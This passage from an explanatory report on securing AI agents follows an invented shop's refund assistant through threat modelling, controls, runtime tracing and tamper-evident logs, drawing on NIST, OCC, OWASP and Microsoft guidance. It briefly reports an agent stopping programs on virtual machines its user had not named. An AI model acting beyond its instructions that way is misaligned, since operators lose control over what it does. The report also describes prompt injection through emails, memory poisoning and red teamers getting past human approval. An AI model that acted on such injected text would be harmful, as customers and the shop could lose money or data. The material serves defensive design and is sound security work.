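NIST goes further on attacks in a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), numbered SP 2400-102 and released on November 9. The draft classifies attacks and defences and defines common terms. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. Comments are open until December 18. The shared vocabulary should help the shop compare security vendors' claims, but the draft does not cover unintentional errors.

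A third line of work concerns identity, meaning how a system determines which agent is making a request and on whose authority. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST has since added two blog posts, most recently *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October.

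The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the project does not aim to manage access for outside agents from untrusted sources, though later stages might. The project could therefore help the shop identify version C to its own payment tool, but it would not help with a customer's personal shopping agent that contacts the shop to claim a refund.

NIST is also reconsidering how organizations should respond to AI incidents. More than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject in May 2026. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the remaining work, including updating NIST's general guidelines for responding to security incidents and further work on monitoring and evidence collection. It also calls for clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. For the shop, clearer responsibilities would mean knowing whether to call the model's supplier or the payment company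 after a night of wrong refunds.

### Guidance written for agents

Two US documents from 2026 deal with agents more directly. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set out ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. One is to validate and secure the monitors, and another is to strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work.

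The document uses the term "SI control incident" for a case in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise limits set by its operator. The term fills a gap in the 2024 profile, whose borrowed definition of an AI incident requires harm to people, property, rights, infrastructure or the environment. When GPT-5.6 Sol stopped programs on three virtual machines that its user had not named, it probably caused a control incident, whether or not anyone lost work.

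The new definition also excludes actions that an attacker instructed the agent to take. If an email with injected instructions triggered a payment, the shop would need a different procedure, though it might not know at first which kind of incident it faced. The practices are also mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. NIST, NSA and CISA say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but a refund assistant does not closely fit that description.

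The second document is closer to the shop's situation. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, wrote a framework for its examiners that applies to uses such as payments and customer service. It covers an agent's purpose and permitted uses, human control, testing, performance monitoring and records for audit. It distinguishes a human in the loop, who typically approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches and can step in. Version A has the first kind of control. Version C has at most the second, and only if someone is watching.

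The OCC's framework also includes a method for sorting agents into risk tiers. NIST's 2024 profile suggests risk tiers too, based on factors such as untruthful output, psychological effects, new security vulnerabilities and unreliable decisions, but the list doesn't include how much the system may do without approval. Versions B and C could therefore end up in the same tier, since they use the same model and documents. The shop would also want to ask, at least, how much money the assistant can move and whether anyone can get it back.

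The two frameworks also differ in who checks compliance. Nobody inspects an organization that says it follows the 2024 profile, whereas a bank has to answer an examiner's questions. The examiner can notice that a control is documented but not used, though how much this helps depends on whether the examiner understands agents.

### Would ordinary security be enough?

One could argue that the shop needs none of this new guidance, because agents mostly repeat old security mistakes and established controls would prevent the damage if organizations applied them properly. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the agency's specialists, supports much of this argument. It describes five bad practices: sharing a person's login with an agent, giving it permanent keys, granting it overly broad access, running it under a user's own account, and relying too much on human approval. Most of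 these caused problems long before agents existed.

Suppose version C uses a permanent key to the payment company's system, and the key ends up in a log file. Anyone who finds it can issue refunds, and the payment company can't tell their requests from the assistant's. Existing standards allow the shop to use access tokens instead, which are temporary digital passes unrelated to the tokens a language model reads. A token might permit one refund of up to $60 on the kettle order and expire after five minutes, so a thief would gain little from stealing it.

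Newer specifications extend this approach to chains of agents. One, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the original authorization from agent to agent and narrow it along the way. This resembles Tallam's rule for limiting an agent's authority.

Many of the remedies described earlier, such as escaping, a separate test database and a unique number for each refund, are also ordinary controls that require no knowledge of language models.

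But suppose a customer with a cracked $60 kettle also bought a $90 toaster, and the assistant refunds the toaster instead. The assistant has its own identity, and its access token permits exactly this refund. The order belongs to the customer, the amount is below the shop's $100 limit, and the money goes to the card used for the purchase. The refund is wrong even though every control works as intended. The same controls would let through a misleading note in the assistant's memory or a draft that states a false return period.

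In the post, NIST acknowledges that established controls have limits. It warns that agents can try unexpected routes to a goal, and that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten login details. It also concedes that there may be no standard for dealing with people who approve requests without reading them. A reader commented that permissions control what an agent can reach, but not what it does with that access. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly stress traditional cybersecurity, while adding that agents raise "novel considerations".

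The argument for ordinary security is strongest when it is about what to do first. Narrow permissions and spending limits would probably prevent more loss for the shop per hour of work than any guidance written specifically for agents. If the worst remaining error is a wrong $100 refund, the shop might reasonably stop there.

NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Access controls would not stop this, because the system that writes the summary has permission both to read the records and to write the summary.

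## Threat models for a particular agent

NIST's profile recommends threat modelling in one line and leaves the method to each organization. Much of the work is writing down facts that no general document can contain. For example, a profile would list the same risks for two shops that use the same model from the same supplier. But if one shop's payment tool can only refund the card used for the purchase, while the other's can send money to any account, a wrong tool call could do far more damage at the second shop.

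A threat model for version C therefore records where the assistant's data comes from, what the assistant may do, who might misuse it, and which of its actions are irreversible. A team can build one in seven steps: draw the data flows, mark the trust boundaries, list what needs protection, trace paths from source to effect, rank the paths, choose controls, and state what evidence would show each control works.

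### Flows and trust boundaries

Suppose version C handles 600 refund claims a month, worth $50 on average. It can refund up to $100 to the card used for the purchase, and it refers larger refunds to an employee. It can read every order, asks for a photo of damaged goods and sends its replies without review. It also keeps free-text notes, which it can use with any customer. All figures in this example are invented.

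The team draws an arrow for every movement of data. Arrows run into the context from the customer's message and photo, the policy pages, the saved emails, the assistant's notes and the tool results. Others run from the model's output to the payment tool, the customer's inbox and the notes. For each arrow, the team asks who can influence the data. Only employees can edit a policy page, but anyone can send an email, so the team marks a trust boundary on the arrow from the saved emails into the context.

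Only the assistant can write the notes, so they seem trustworthy, but outsiders can influence them through the messages and emails it reads.

The diagram should also include arrows that don't start or end at the model. For example, the courier's system sends each delivery date to the order database, and the 30-day refund rule depends on that date.

### What to protect, and from whom

The shop needs to protect its money, its customers' personal data and their right to a refund when a claim is valid. The team then marks the actions that nobody can undo. An employee can correct a bad note, but can't recall an email that disclosed someone's address and may not be able to recover a wrong refund. Actions that can't be undone need stricter controls, even if they rarely go wrong.

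Tallam, whose design limits an agent's authority, also gives a threat model for agents that work with a company's records. It lists five kinds of adversary: malicious users or people with stolen accounts, people who plant hostile content, compromised tools, malicious agents, and insiders. The shop can leave out malicious agents until it uses more than one agent. The other four could be, in order, a dishonest customer, a stranger who sends an email, the supplier of the parcel-tracking tool, and an employee.

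Tallam also states what attackers can't do, such as forge a digital signature without the key, and lists what the threat model excludes, including whether the AI's answers are accurate. That exclusion is reasonable in a paper about permissions, but a shop that copied it could miss the coffee machine refund, which involved no attacker and no forbidden action. The shop therefore needs a list of possible accidents as well as its list of adversaries.

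Some experts also want threat models in which the AI itself is the attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, ranks threat models for AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on as the fifth most cost-effective priority, one place below a risk-management framework for agents. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that could profit from such priorities. For a refund assistant that can't run code or reach other computers, the shop can probably treat unwanted behaviour by the model as another kind of accident.

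### Six paths, with likelihood and loss

The team can trace a path forwards from a source, by asking what a stranger's email could lead to, or backwards from an effect, by asking what could cause a wrong payment. Tracing backwards is better at finding accidents, because it doesn't assume an attacker. It also makes the team decide early which effects would harm the shop most.

| Path | From source to effect | Cases per month (invented) | Loss per case (invented) | Expected monthly loss |
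|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | A customer reports damage that never happened → the assistant pays | 12 | $50 | $600 |
| Fake refund page | A stranger's saved email gives a false address for the refund form → the assistant sends it to customers | 0.02 | $15,000 | $300 |
| Wrong order | A message names no order → the model picks a more expensive item → the assistant pays too much | 6 | $40 | $240 |
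| Leaked address | The search returns another customer's email → the reply includes that customer's address | 0.5 | $400 | $200 |
| Restarted return period | The shop sends back a repaired item → the order database records a new delivery date → the assistant refunds an old order | 3 | $60 | $180 |
| Lasting note | A saved email states a false rule → the assistant copies it into a note → it pays later claims without photos | 0.05 | $3,000 | $150 |

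The expected monthly loss is the number of cases per month multiplied by the loss per case. A frequency of 0.02 cases per month means about one case every four years.

The most expensive path on average does not depend on a fault in the AI, since a dishonest customer could also fool an employee. To judge the assistant fairly, the shop should compare its current losses from false claims with those from before it had an assistant.

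Averages can also hide large losses. The fake refund page has half the expected loss of false claims, but it could cost the shop $15,000 at once. Its frequency is little more than a guess. If the true frequency is between 0.005 and 0.1 a month, the expected loss is between $75 and $1,500 a month, which could put this path at the top or bottom of the ranking. The shop therefore shouldn't rely on the exact order of rare paths, and should instead consider whether a cheap control would block each one. For common paths, such as the wrong order, the shop can soon replace its guesses with counts.

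### When every component works correctly

The restarted return period is a path that the shop would miss if it reviewed each component separately.

1. The shop delivers a $60 kettle in March.
2. In June the customer sends it in for a new lid. The shop fits the lid and posts the kettle back.
3. The courier reports the second delivery, and the order database replaces the March date with the June one.
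4. Nine days later the customer reports a crack and sends a photo.
5. The assistant finds a delivery date nine days ago, applies the 30-day rule and refunds $60.

The courier reported a real delivery. The database keeps the latest date, which is the right one for a customer who asks where a parcel is. The policy page is current, the model applied the policy correctly, and the payment tool refunded the right customer within the limit. However, the shop meant the 30 days to run from the first delivery. An employee handling the claim might have noticed that the order was from March, but no component was built to check that.

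The team finds this path by following the delivery date from the courier to the payment and asking at each arrow what the date means. The path resembles the leaks that Tallam's session tracking is meant to prevent. In those leaks, an agent reads a confidential document and then emails an outsider, and each action is permitted on its own.

### Controls and the evidence for them

The team next chooses a control for each path and writes down what would show that it works.

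| Path | Control | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Ask for the item back before paying more than $30 | In a monthly sample, returned items have the reported damage |
| Fake refund page | The harness removes links to any site that isn't on the shop's list | Test replies with outside links reach the inbox without them |
| Wrong order | The harness asks the customer to choose if several recent orders could match | In tests with two orders, no payment goes out before the customer chooses |
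| Leaked address | The search covers only documents the customer may see | A decoy email from another account never appears in the context |
| Restarted return period | The harness counts from the first delivery | A test order with a recent second delivery gets no automatic refund |
| Lasting note | Notes have fixed fields and apply to one customer | A marked sentence in a test email never reaches another customer's session |

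Evidence that a control works should come from a test that could show it failing. The decoy email is a good test because the team knows exactly what to look for. A month without complaints about leaked addresses is weak evidence, because a customer may not know that the assistant disclosed their address. Some gaps will remain even with good tests, since removing links, for example, would not stop a reply from giving a fraudster's phone number.

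Two controls may also protect less than they seem to. Two checks that each miss 10% of false claims will together miss 1% only if their errors are independent. If the same model reads both the message and the photo, a false claim that gets past one check may well get past the other.

*The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes advice from Steve Wilson, who co-led the latest OWASP list of risks for language-model applications. Wilson recommends read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Constantin notes that Wilson also works for a security company. The advice fits the shop well, but a policy check would stop the restarted return period only if it used the right delivery date.

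### Microsoft's taxonomy and a year of attacks

A team can trace only the paths it thinks of, and lists of known failures can help it think of more. In April 2025, Microsoft published a taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents, based on interviews, threat modelling across companies and its own early experience. It revised the taxonomy in June 2026, after a year of red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses.

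Agents had also changed. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* cites OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026. A security audit soon found 512 vulnerabilities in it, and more than 1,800 exposed installations leaked login details in the first week. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had come into everyday use, and the taxonomy's first edition had no category for them.

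The revision adds seven failure modes. Microsoft recommends asking whether each category can occur in a particular system, under what conditions, and whether a control would detect or prevent it. The last column applies these questions to version C.

| Addition | Meaning | Could it occur in version C? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A supplier's component contains hostile instructions in plain language | Yes, through the parcel-tracking tool |
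| Goal hijacking | Text that seems to belong to the task changes the agent's final goal | Yes, through messages and saved emails |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims an identity or permission that another agent doesn't verify | No, because there is only one agent |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Images or screen content carry instructions to the agent | Partly, because customers send photos |
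| Session context contamination | Early information biases later steps, though no single step triggers a control | Yes, in a long conversation |
| Abuse of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) or plugins | A tool exploits the trust that the protocol places in it | Yes, if the parcel-tracking tool uses MCP |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | Yes, if it tells a customer about the $100 limit |

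A team shouldn't judge a category by its name. The visual attack is relevant to Version C because the model reads customers' photos, and a photo can contain text. The shop might skip this row because Version C doesn't operate a screen.

Microsoft's red teamers defeated human approval more often than any other safeguard. Approval can still be useful, but a shop that relies on it for refunds over $100 should test it like any other control.

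Instructions injected into outside content were the most reliable way into a system, and the red teamers often combined them with memory poisoning. Session contamination was hard to detect because most systems had no way to analyse a whole session. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on learning how the agent worked, which the red teamers could often do by asking it.

These findings come from agents in actual use, so they are more relevant to the shop than a laboratory benchmark. But Microsoft's summary gives frequencies only in words such as "high", and skilled attackers were trying to cause the failures. The findings are good evidence that these attacks are possible, but they don't provide a figure for the shop's column of monthly cases.

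### OWASP's two lists

OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), published in December 2025, covers agents that plan, decide and act across a workflow. OWASP released the 2026 edition of its separate *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP now uses the LLM list for models that are components of an application and the agentic list for models that act, with tools and memory. Version B falls mainly under the LLM list, while both apply to version C.

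The 2026 LLM list begins with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply-chain risks, and poisoned data or models. The other five entries are unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. The team's six paths omit at least one of these ten entries, unbounded consumption, in which someone makes the application use far more computing than the shop expected to pay for. A single message could send version C into a long series of searches and retries, and nothing in the table limits that cost. The team should add unbounded consumption as a seventh path, with a limit on steps and spending per session as its control.

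Practitioners' votes decided the rankings in earlier editions. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. ReversingLabs reports that classifiers sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail, about 86% of the total. The votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders gave the incidents less weight so that one unusual year of data could not override the practitioners' judgment.

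The effect of these weights is easiest to see with invented scores out of 100. Suppose one risk gets 30 from voters and 90 from the incident data, while another gets 40 from both:

0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 90 = 45

0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 40 = 40

Voters preferred the second risk, but the incidents move the first ahead of it. If the votes and incidents differed less, the order would often stay unchanged.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, supported by both practitioner votes and incident data. The two sources disagreed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the votes and near the top in the incident data. It rose from ninth to seventh. OWASP's explanation, quoted by Invicti, is that when a model's output drives a decision or tool call, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". The wrong-order path is an example.

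Voters, by contrast, put prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's view that "the public count understates the risk", because companies work hard to prevent these attacks.

### What incident counts can measure

A public count depends on more than how dangerous a risk is:

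recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone reports

Suppose attackers make 10,000 injection attempts, 0.5% succeed, and victims report a tenth of those. The database gains 5 records. Another failure has only 500 opportunities, but nobody guards against it and it happens 20% of the time. At the same reporting rate, it adds 10 records. If a company used these counts to move its budget away from injection defenses, the number of successful attacks could soon rise sharply.

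OWASP's explanation is therefore plausible, but a low count alone can't confirm it. The count might also be low because injection is rare, because victims don't notice it, or because a classifier files injections that stole data under sensitive information disclosure. Controlled tests, such as those by Peters-Gill and colleagues, are better evidence that the danger is real, at least for older models.

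Reporting bias could also make misinformation rank higher on the list. Courts publish their decisions about invented citations, so those errors are unusually visible. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products that many organizations use. If one shop's database restarts its return period, probably nobody else will hear about it. The shop should use the incident data to look for paths it has missed, and its own claims to estimate how often they occur.

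The votes have a different bias, because they reflect what security practitioners worry about, and some of them work for companies that sell protection. The ranking also compares risks across many organizations, so it shouldn't set the shop's priorities. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth even though OWASP widened the category's scope. Advait Patel, a cloud-security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says it fell because more urgent risks ranked above it, "not because output handling got safe".

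OWASP's main advice is to stop trying to build "a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model can't cause serious harm. This works well for payments, where the shop can set a firm limit. It works less well for misinformation, because limiting an agent's permissions doesn't ensure that it states the correct return period. For that, OWASP recommends using reliable, current sources and checking claims before acting on them.

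### Overlapping catalogues

The same path often fits several entries. The lasting note could count as misinformation or a retrieval weakness under OWASP's LLM list, and as memory poisoning under Microsoft's taxonomy. The shop should record the path once, with several labels, and choose its controls by following the path.

Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a practitioner's guide to the list, describes a diagram in which OWASP sorts the entries into ways in, amplifiers and final impacts. Some entries belong in more than one group. Excessive agency, for example, usually makes another failure worse, but an attack can also start there, such as through a compromised tool. Eric also found that the defences for six of the ten entries rely mainly on narrow permissions, access checks outside the model, and checks on output at the point of use, so a team that applies these well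 has covered much of the list.

Overlap also makes it easier to satisfy several frameworks at once. According to Invicti, an appendix to the 2026 list maps its entries to nine other frameworks, including NIST AI 600-1 and the agentic list. But a threat model can cover every entry and still miss a way the agent can fail. The restarted return period, for example, fits none of OWASP's ten LLM entries well, because the model was not fooled and its answer followed from the data it had.

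### When the threat model goes out of date

Suppose the shop gives version C a tool that sends replacements for damaged goods. A customer receives a replacement kettle and later asks for a refund on the original order. The replacement tool worked correctly, and the payment tool finds no earlier refund for the order, so it pays the customer $60 on top of the new kettle.

A review of the new tool alone would miss this path, because the fault is in how the two tools combine. With n tools, the number of pairs to consider is

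n(n − 1)/2

Version C had three tools, for orders, parcel tracking and payments, which made three pairs. The fourth tool raises the number to six. Most pairs will be harmless, but the team has to look at those in which both tools affect the same money or data.

Existing controls may not cover the new tool either. If the shop requires approval for refunds over $100, the assistant could still send a $150 replacement without approval. Tallam recommends basing approval on what an action can do, regardless of how the agent carries it out. The shop's rule would then cover any action that gives a customer more than $100 in value.

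Without any decision by the shop, the supplier of the parcel-tracking tool may rewrite the tool's description, or the model's developer may replace an old version of the model. Microsoft recommends locking every outside tool description to a specific version, watching for changes and treating the text as code. The shop should also review its threat model when it adds a source of documents, widens a permission or raises a spending limit.

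The catalogues also change, so a shop that writes down a risk's code without the year may later look up the wrong risk. LLM06, for example, changed from excessive agency in OWASP's 2025 list to unbounded consumption in the 2026 list. On August 5, 2026, Eric found that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the 2026 edition was already available elsewhere on the site.

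Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to relying on controls chosen in advance. According to ReversingLabs, he argues that an agent behaves in new ways on every run, so nobody can approve its behaviour beforehand, and that developers should concentrate on detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. The shop can still enforce a $100 limit without predicting what the model will do. But the team had to predict the six paths and how often each would occur, and it will need records of actual refunds to find out where those predictions were wrong.

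## What to record while an agent runs, and what the records can show

If the records show that version C made two wrong-order refunds in a month, rather than the six in the threat-model table, the shop can work on something else first. The records may also contain failures that nobody thought to put in the table.

### Why tests before release are not enough

A pre-release test, like a threat model, goes out of date when the tools, documents or customers change. If the shop tests version C in May and a developer updates the order tool in June, the May results are for a system the shop no longer runs, even though the model and its instructions haven't changed.

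The shop couldn't test every sequence of actions even if nothing changed. An agent that chooses among four actions at each of eight steps can take 4⁸ = 65,536 different paths, before counting the different amounts and order numbers it might use. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) adds that the number of steps ranges from a handful to thousands, and that an agent able to write code can give itself new tools. The paper concludes that "there is no single behavior to verify".

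A sequence of steps can also cause harm even when each step is allowed. In one of their examples, a bank keeps its advisers' information about pending deals away from its traders. The advisers' agent reads about a deal and then asks the traders' agent for help with a task. After the reply, the advisers' agent may have information from both groups. Neither agent exceeded its permissions, so testing each one separately would reveal nothing wrong.

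Tests are still the cheapest way to find common faults before they cost money. The shop also needs monitoring, which NIST's 2024 profile recommends, and monitoring depends on what the harness records.

### Tracing one wrong refund

Suppose a customer reports a cracked $60 kettle that came in the same order as a $25 set of mugs. Version C refunds $85. The customer doesn't complain, but an employee notices the amount while checking the month's accounts and opens the trace.

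| Field | What the trace contains | What the employee can check |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Assistant 3.2, order tool 2.4, and the exact model that replied | What changed since the last correct refund |
| Source of each passage | Returns policy, version 7, second chunk | Whether the model had the current rule |
| Tool arguments and results | The order lookup returned `amount: 85`, and the model then requested a payment of $85 | Where the wrong figure first appeared |
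| Authority used | A refund of up to $100 on this order, for the logged-in customer | Whether the payment was within the assistant's limits |
| Approvals | None, because the refund was under $100 | Whether a person saw the case |
| Final state | The payment company's record shows $85 paid | What actually happened to the money |

The employee can work backwards from the payment:

1. The payment company sent $85, so the error is in the refund itself and not just in the message to the customer.
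2. The model had requested $85, so the payment tool worked correctly.
3. The order tool had already returned 85, so the model didn't invent the figure.
4. In traces from version 2.3 of the order tool, `amount` is the price of one item. In version 2.4 it is the total for the order.

The developer had changed the field's meaning but not the tool's description, which still listed it as the item's price, so the shop should fix the tool. Without version numbers in the trace, the employee would have seen only that the model requested too much, and the shop might have spent days rewriting the model's instructions.

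The employee can then search for other refunds made with version 2.4. Suppose there are 40, and all 11 that involved orders with several items were too high. Customers who receive too much money seldom report it, so complaints would have revealed few of these errors.

The authority and approval fields matter most when people disagree about who allowed an action. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) cites a problem in financial companies called authority creep. A company starts with a cautious pilot and gradually relaxes its confirmation requirements, until the agent has powers that nobody decided to give it. When someone challenges a decision, no team can reconstruct who authorized it. A record of the authority behind each action would let the company notice the change earlier.

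The rules that the harness applied also belong in the trace. Joshi and colleagues built a prototype that records which rule decided each action, along with a hash of the full rule set. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. An investigator can use the recorded hash to identify which version of the rules was in force, if the company has kept the old versions.

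### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If the shop invented its own names for these fields, other companies' software wouldn't recognize them. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes how programs record and export traces and measurements. Its traces consist of spans, each covering one operation, such as a tool call, and containing a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. The project's conventions for generative AI define names for the operations and fields.

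These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that on August 21 their status was "Development" and they had no official release. Greptime (2026), a vendor, lists additions in each of the five versions before the move, including conventions for the Model Context Protocol and a span for retrieval. One version also replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A search for only the old name will miss every newer record, which can look like a drop in traffic. Wang recommends pinning the version in use and testing it like any other interface.

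OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides some of the fields that the shop needs. It has a field for the agent's version, and separate fields for the model requested and the model that generated the response, so the shop could notice if its supplier substituted another model. The shop would have to add its own fields for other parts of the refund trace. The data-source field on an agent's span identifies a collection of documents, but the employee needed the particular passage and its version. The page lists no fields for approvals or for the authority behind an action. It has a field for errors, but the $85 refund caused no error.

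Recording the full messages, including tool arguments and results, is optional, and OpenTelemetry warns that they are likely to contain personal data. A developer who turns on tracing with default settings might therefore record how long the order lookup took and how many tokens were used, but not the figure 85.

Providers may report different quantities in the same standard field, and Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns about this for token counts. If a request has 10,000 input tokens and 8,000 of them are cached from an earlier request, one provider may report 10,000 input tokens and another 2,000. The OpenTelemetry conventions call for the larger number, but a program that copies a provider's figure unadjusted may record the smaller one. Comparing the two providers' costs would then be misleading.

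### Rules that cover a whole path

Traces are useful during a run as well as after it, because a rule can take earlier steps into account, as it does when the shop adds up all refunds for an order. Kaptein and colleagues describe a run as a path of steps, each with a type, an input and an output. A rule j is then a function

π(j)(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, P is its path so far, s\* is its proposed next action, and Σ is a record shared by all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Most practical rules return only 0 or 1.

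Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action, and ignores the path. Instructions in a prompt don't fit the formula, because they make a violation less likely but don't prevent it.

One of the paper's rules is meant to prevent data leaks. The company gives each source of data a sensitivity label. If the proposed action sends data outside, the rule returns

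highest sensitivity read so far / highest possible sensitivity

and otherwise it returns 0. Suppose the shop uses a scale from 0 to 4, with 1 for the customer's own order and 4 for another customer's email. After the assistant has read only the order, its reply scores 1/4, or 0.25. If the search has also returned another customer's email, the same reply scores 4/4, or 1, and the harness can hold it back. A filter that read only the reply could not apply this rule, because the wording might be identical in both cases.

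The rule is crude, since the assistant may have ignored the other customer's email. A blocked reply costs the shop some time, so it has to decide how high a score to accept. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of several rules as

v = 1 − (1 − π(1)) × (1 − π(2)) × …

If the leak rule returns 0.25 and a rule about unusually long runs returns 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4. This is a true probability only if the rules' scores are accurate and independent. The 0.25 came from a label that the shop chose, and two rules that react to the same email would count that email twice. The paper lists risk calibration as an open problem.

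The company sets a limit on the expected number of violations across all its agents and tries to get as much useful work done as possible within that limit. It needs the second goal because a system could meet the limit by blocking every action.

A harness that checks an action against the rules before running it can block the action, refer it to an employee or require another step first. If it only checks the trace afterwards, it can report a violation but not prevent it. A company that uses another firm's agent may only be able to check afterwards, because some suppliers provide logs but no way to intercept an action.

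The harness can apply such rules quickly if it keeps a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether anyone has approved the action, instead of rereading the whole path at every step. In early measurements on one machine, the prototype by Joshi and colleagues checked an action in less than 10 milliseconds.

Writing the right rules is harder. The leak rule would not have stopped the $85 refund. A rule capping refunds at the item's price would have stopped it, but only if the price came from somewhere other than the faulty order tool. Kaptein and colleagues argue well that some rules need the whole path, but they report no experiments, so there is no evidence in the paper of how many failures such rules would prevent.

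### What a series of successes can prove

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 independent test refunds and all of them are right. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For n successes and no failures, the bound is approximately 3/n.

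A retailer that handles 50,000 refunds a month could pass this test and still make

0.003 × 50,000 = 150

wrong refunds a month. The true number might also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two. At the shop's 600 claims a month, the same bound allows about two wrong refunds, which may be acceptable at $50 each. The retailer would need about 30,000 successful runs without a failure to bring its bound down to five a month.

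The calculation is valid only if the check catches every failure and the runs are independent. If the check misses half of the wrong refunds, the bound doubles to about 0.6%. If a team runs 100 different requests ten times each, and each request always gives the same result, the 1,000 runs test only 100 cases and the bound is 3%.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. If one odd phrase always causes a wrong refund, but ordinary customers use it only once in a million messages, a test of 1,000 ordinary messages has about a 0.1% chance of including it. An attacker who has found the phrase can use it in every message, so the 0.3% bound doesn't apply to their requests.

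A change to the system causes a similar problem. A thousand correct refunds with version 2.3 of the order tool are no evidence about version 2.4, which needs its own tests. Even 1,000 new tests would miss the fault if every test order contained a single item, because the order total would equal the item's price and every refund would be correct.

Traces from real customers help because they include orders the testers didn't think of. The shop should check a random sample of them, not only the cases that led to complaints. If 300 randomly chosen refunds from one month are all correct, the upper bound on the error rate for refunds of that kind is about 1%. That is weaker than the bound from the 1,000 tests, but it applies to the shop's actual customers.

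### Missing events and unreliable explanations

A trace contains only what someone set up the software to record. Many companies send their model traffic through a gateway, a program that can log every request to a model. Wang, writing for a company that sells one, notes that a gateway can't log searches, planning or tool calls that happen elsewhere in the application. Those parts need their own recording code. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that adding this code to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, and that the code needs maintenance as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the result.

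Companies also discard traces to save space. If the shop keeps a random tenth of them, it will have no trace for about 90% of its wrong refunds. It should probably keep all traces that include a payment and discard some where a customer only asked about opening hours.

An agent that can run code may also call a tool without going through the harness, and then no trace of the call will exist. The shop can look for missing events by comparing its traces with an independent list. If the payment company reports 412 refunds and the shop has traces for only 409, the shop needs to find out what happened in the other three.

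Traces often include the model's own explanation of an action, which can suggest why the model acted but doesn't prove it. After the $85 refund, the model might write that it had refunded the price of the kettle. That would be a reasonable reading of the tool's description, but it would be false. The model generates its explanation from its context, like any other output, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the computation that produced the payment request.

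The shop can test an explanation by replaying the run with payments disabled. The employee changes `amount: 85` to `amount: 60`, leaves everything else the same, and repeats the run 20 times. If the model now requests $60 almost every time, the tool's result determined the payment, regardless of the explanation the model wrote. This test works only if the trace contains the complete context. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their record is incomplete because it contains the names of the attributes behind a decision but not their values.

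### Logs that someone has changed

Neither the agent nor the people whose actions appear in the trace should be able to edit it. An employee who approved a fraudulent refund might try to delete the approval, and so might an attacker with access to the shop's systems. Tallam cites an old computer security principle, that a system which can't prevent a break-in should at least record it reliably.

A chain of hashes makes changes easier to detect. For each event e, the logging program computes

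h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

where H is the hash function and h(i−1) is the hash of the previous entry. If someone later changes the refund in entry 50 from $85 to $60, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. However, a person who controls the whole log can recompute all the later hashes, or delete the last few entries and leave a valid but shorter chain. The shop can prevent both tricks from going unnoticed by sending the latest hash to another company every hour.

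Tallam reports that tamper detection worked as designed in a test implementation. The prototype by Joshi and colleagues has weaker protection. Its program only adds entries, but nothing in the log would reveal a change made by other means. Neither design can check whether an entry was true when the program wrote it, so a log containing the order tool's misleading 85 would still be intact.

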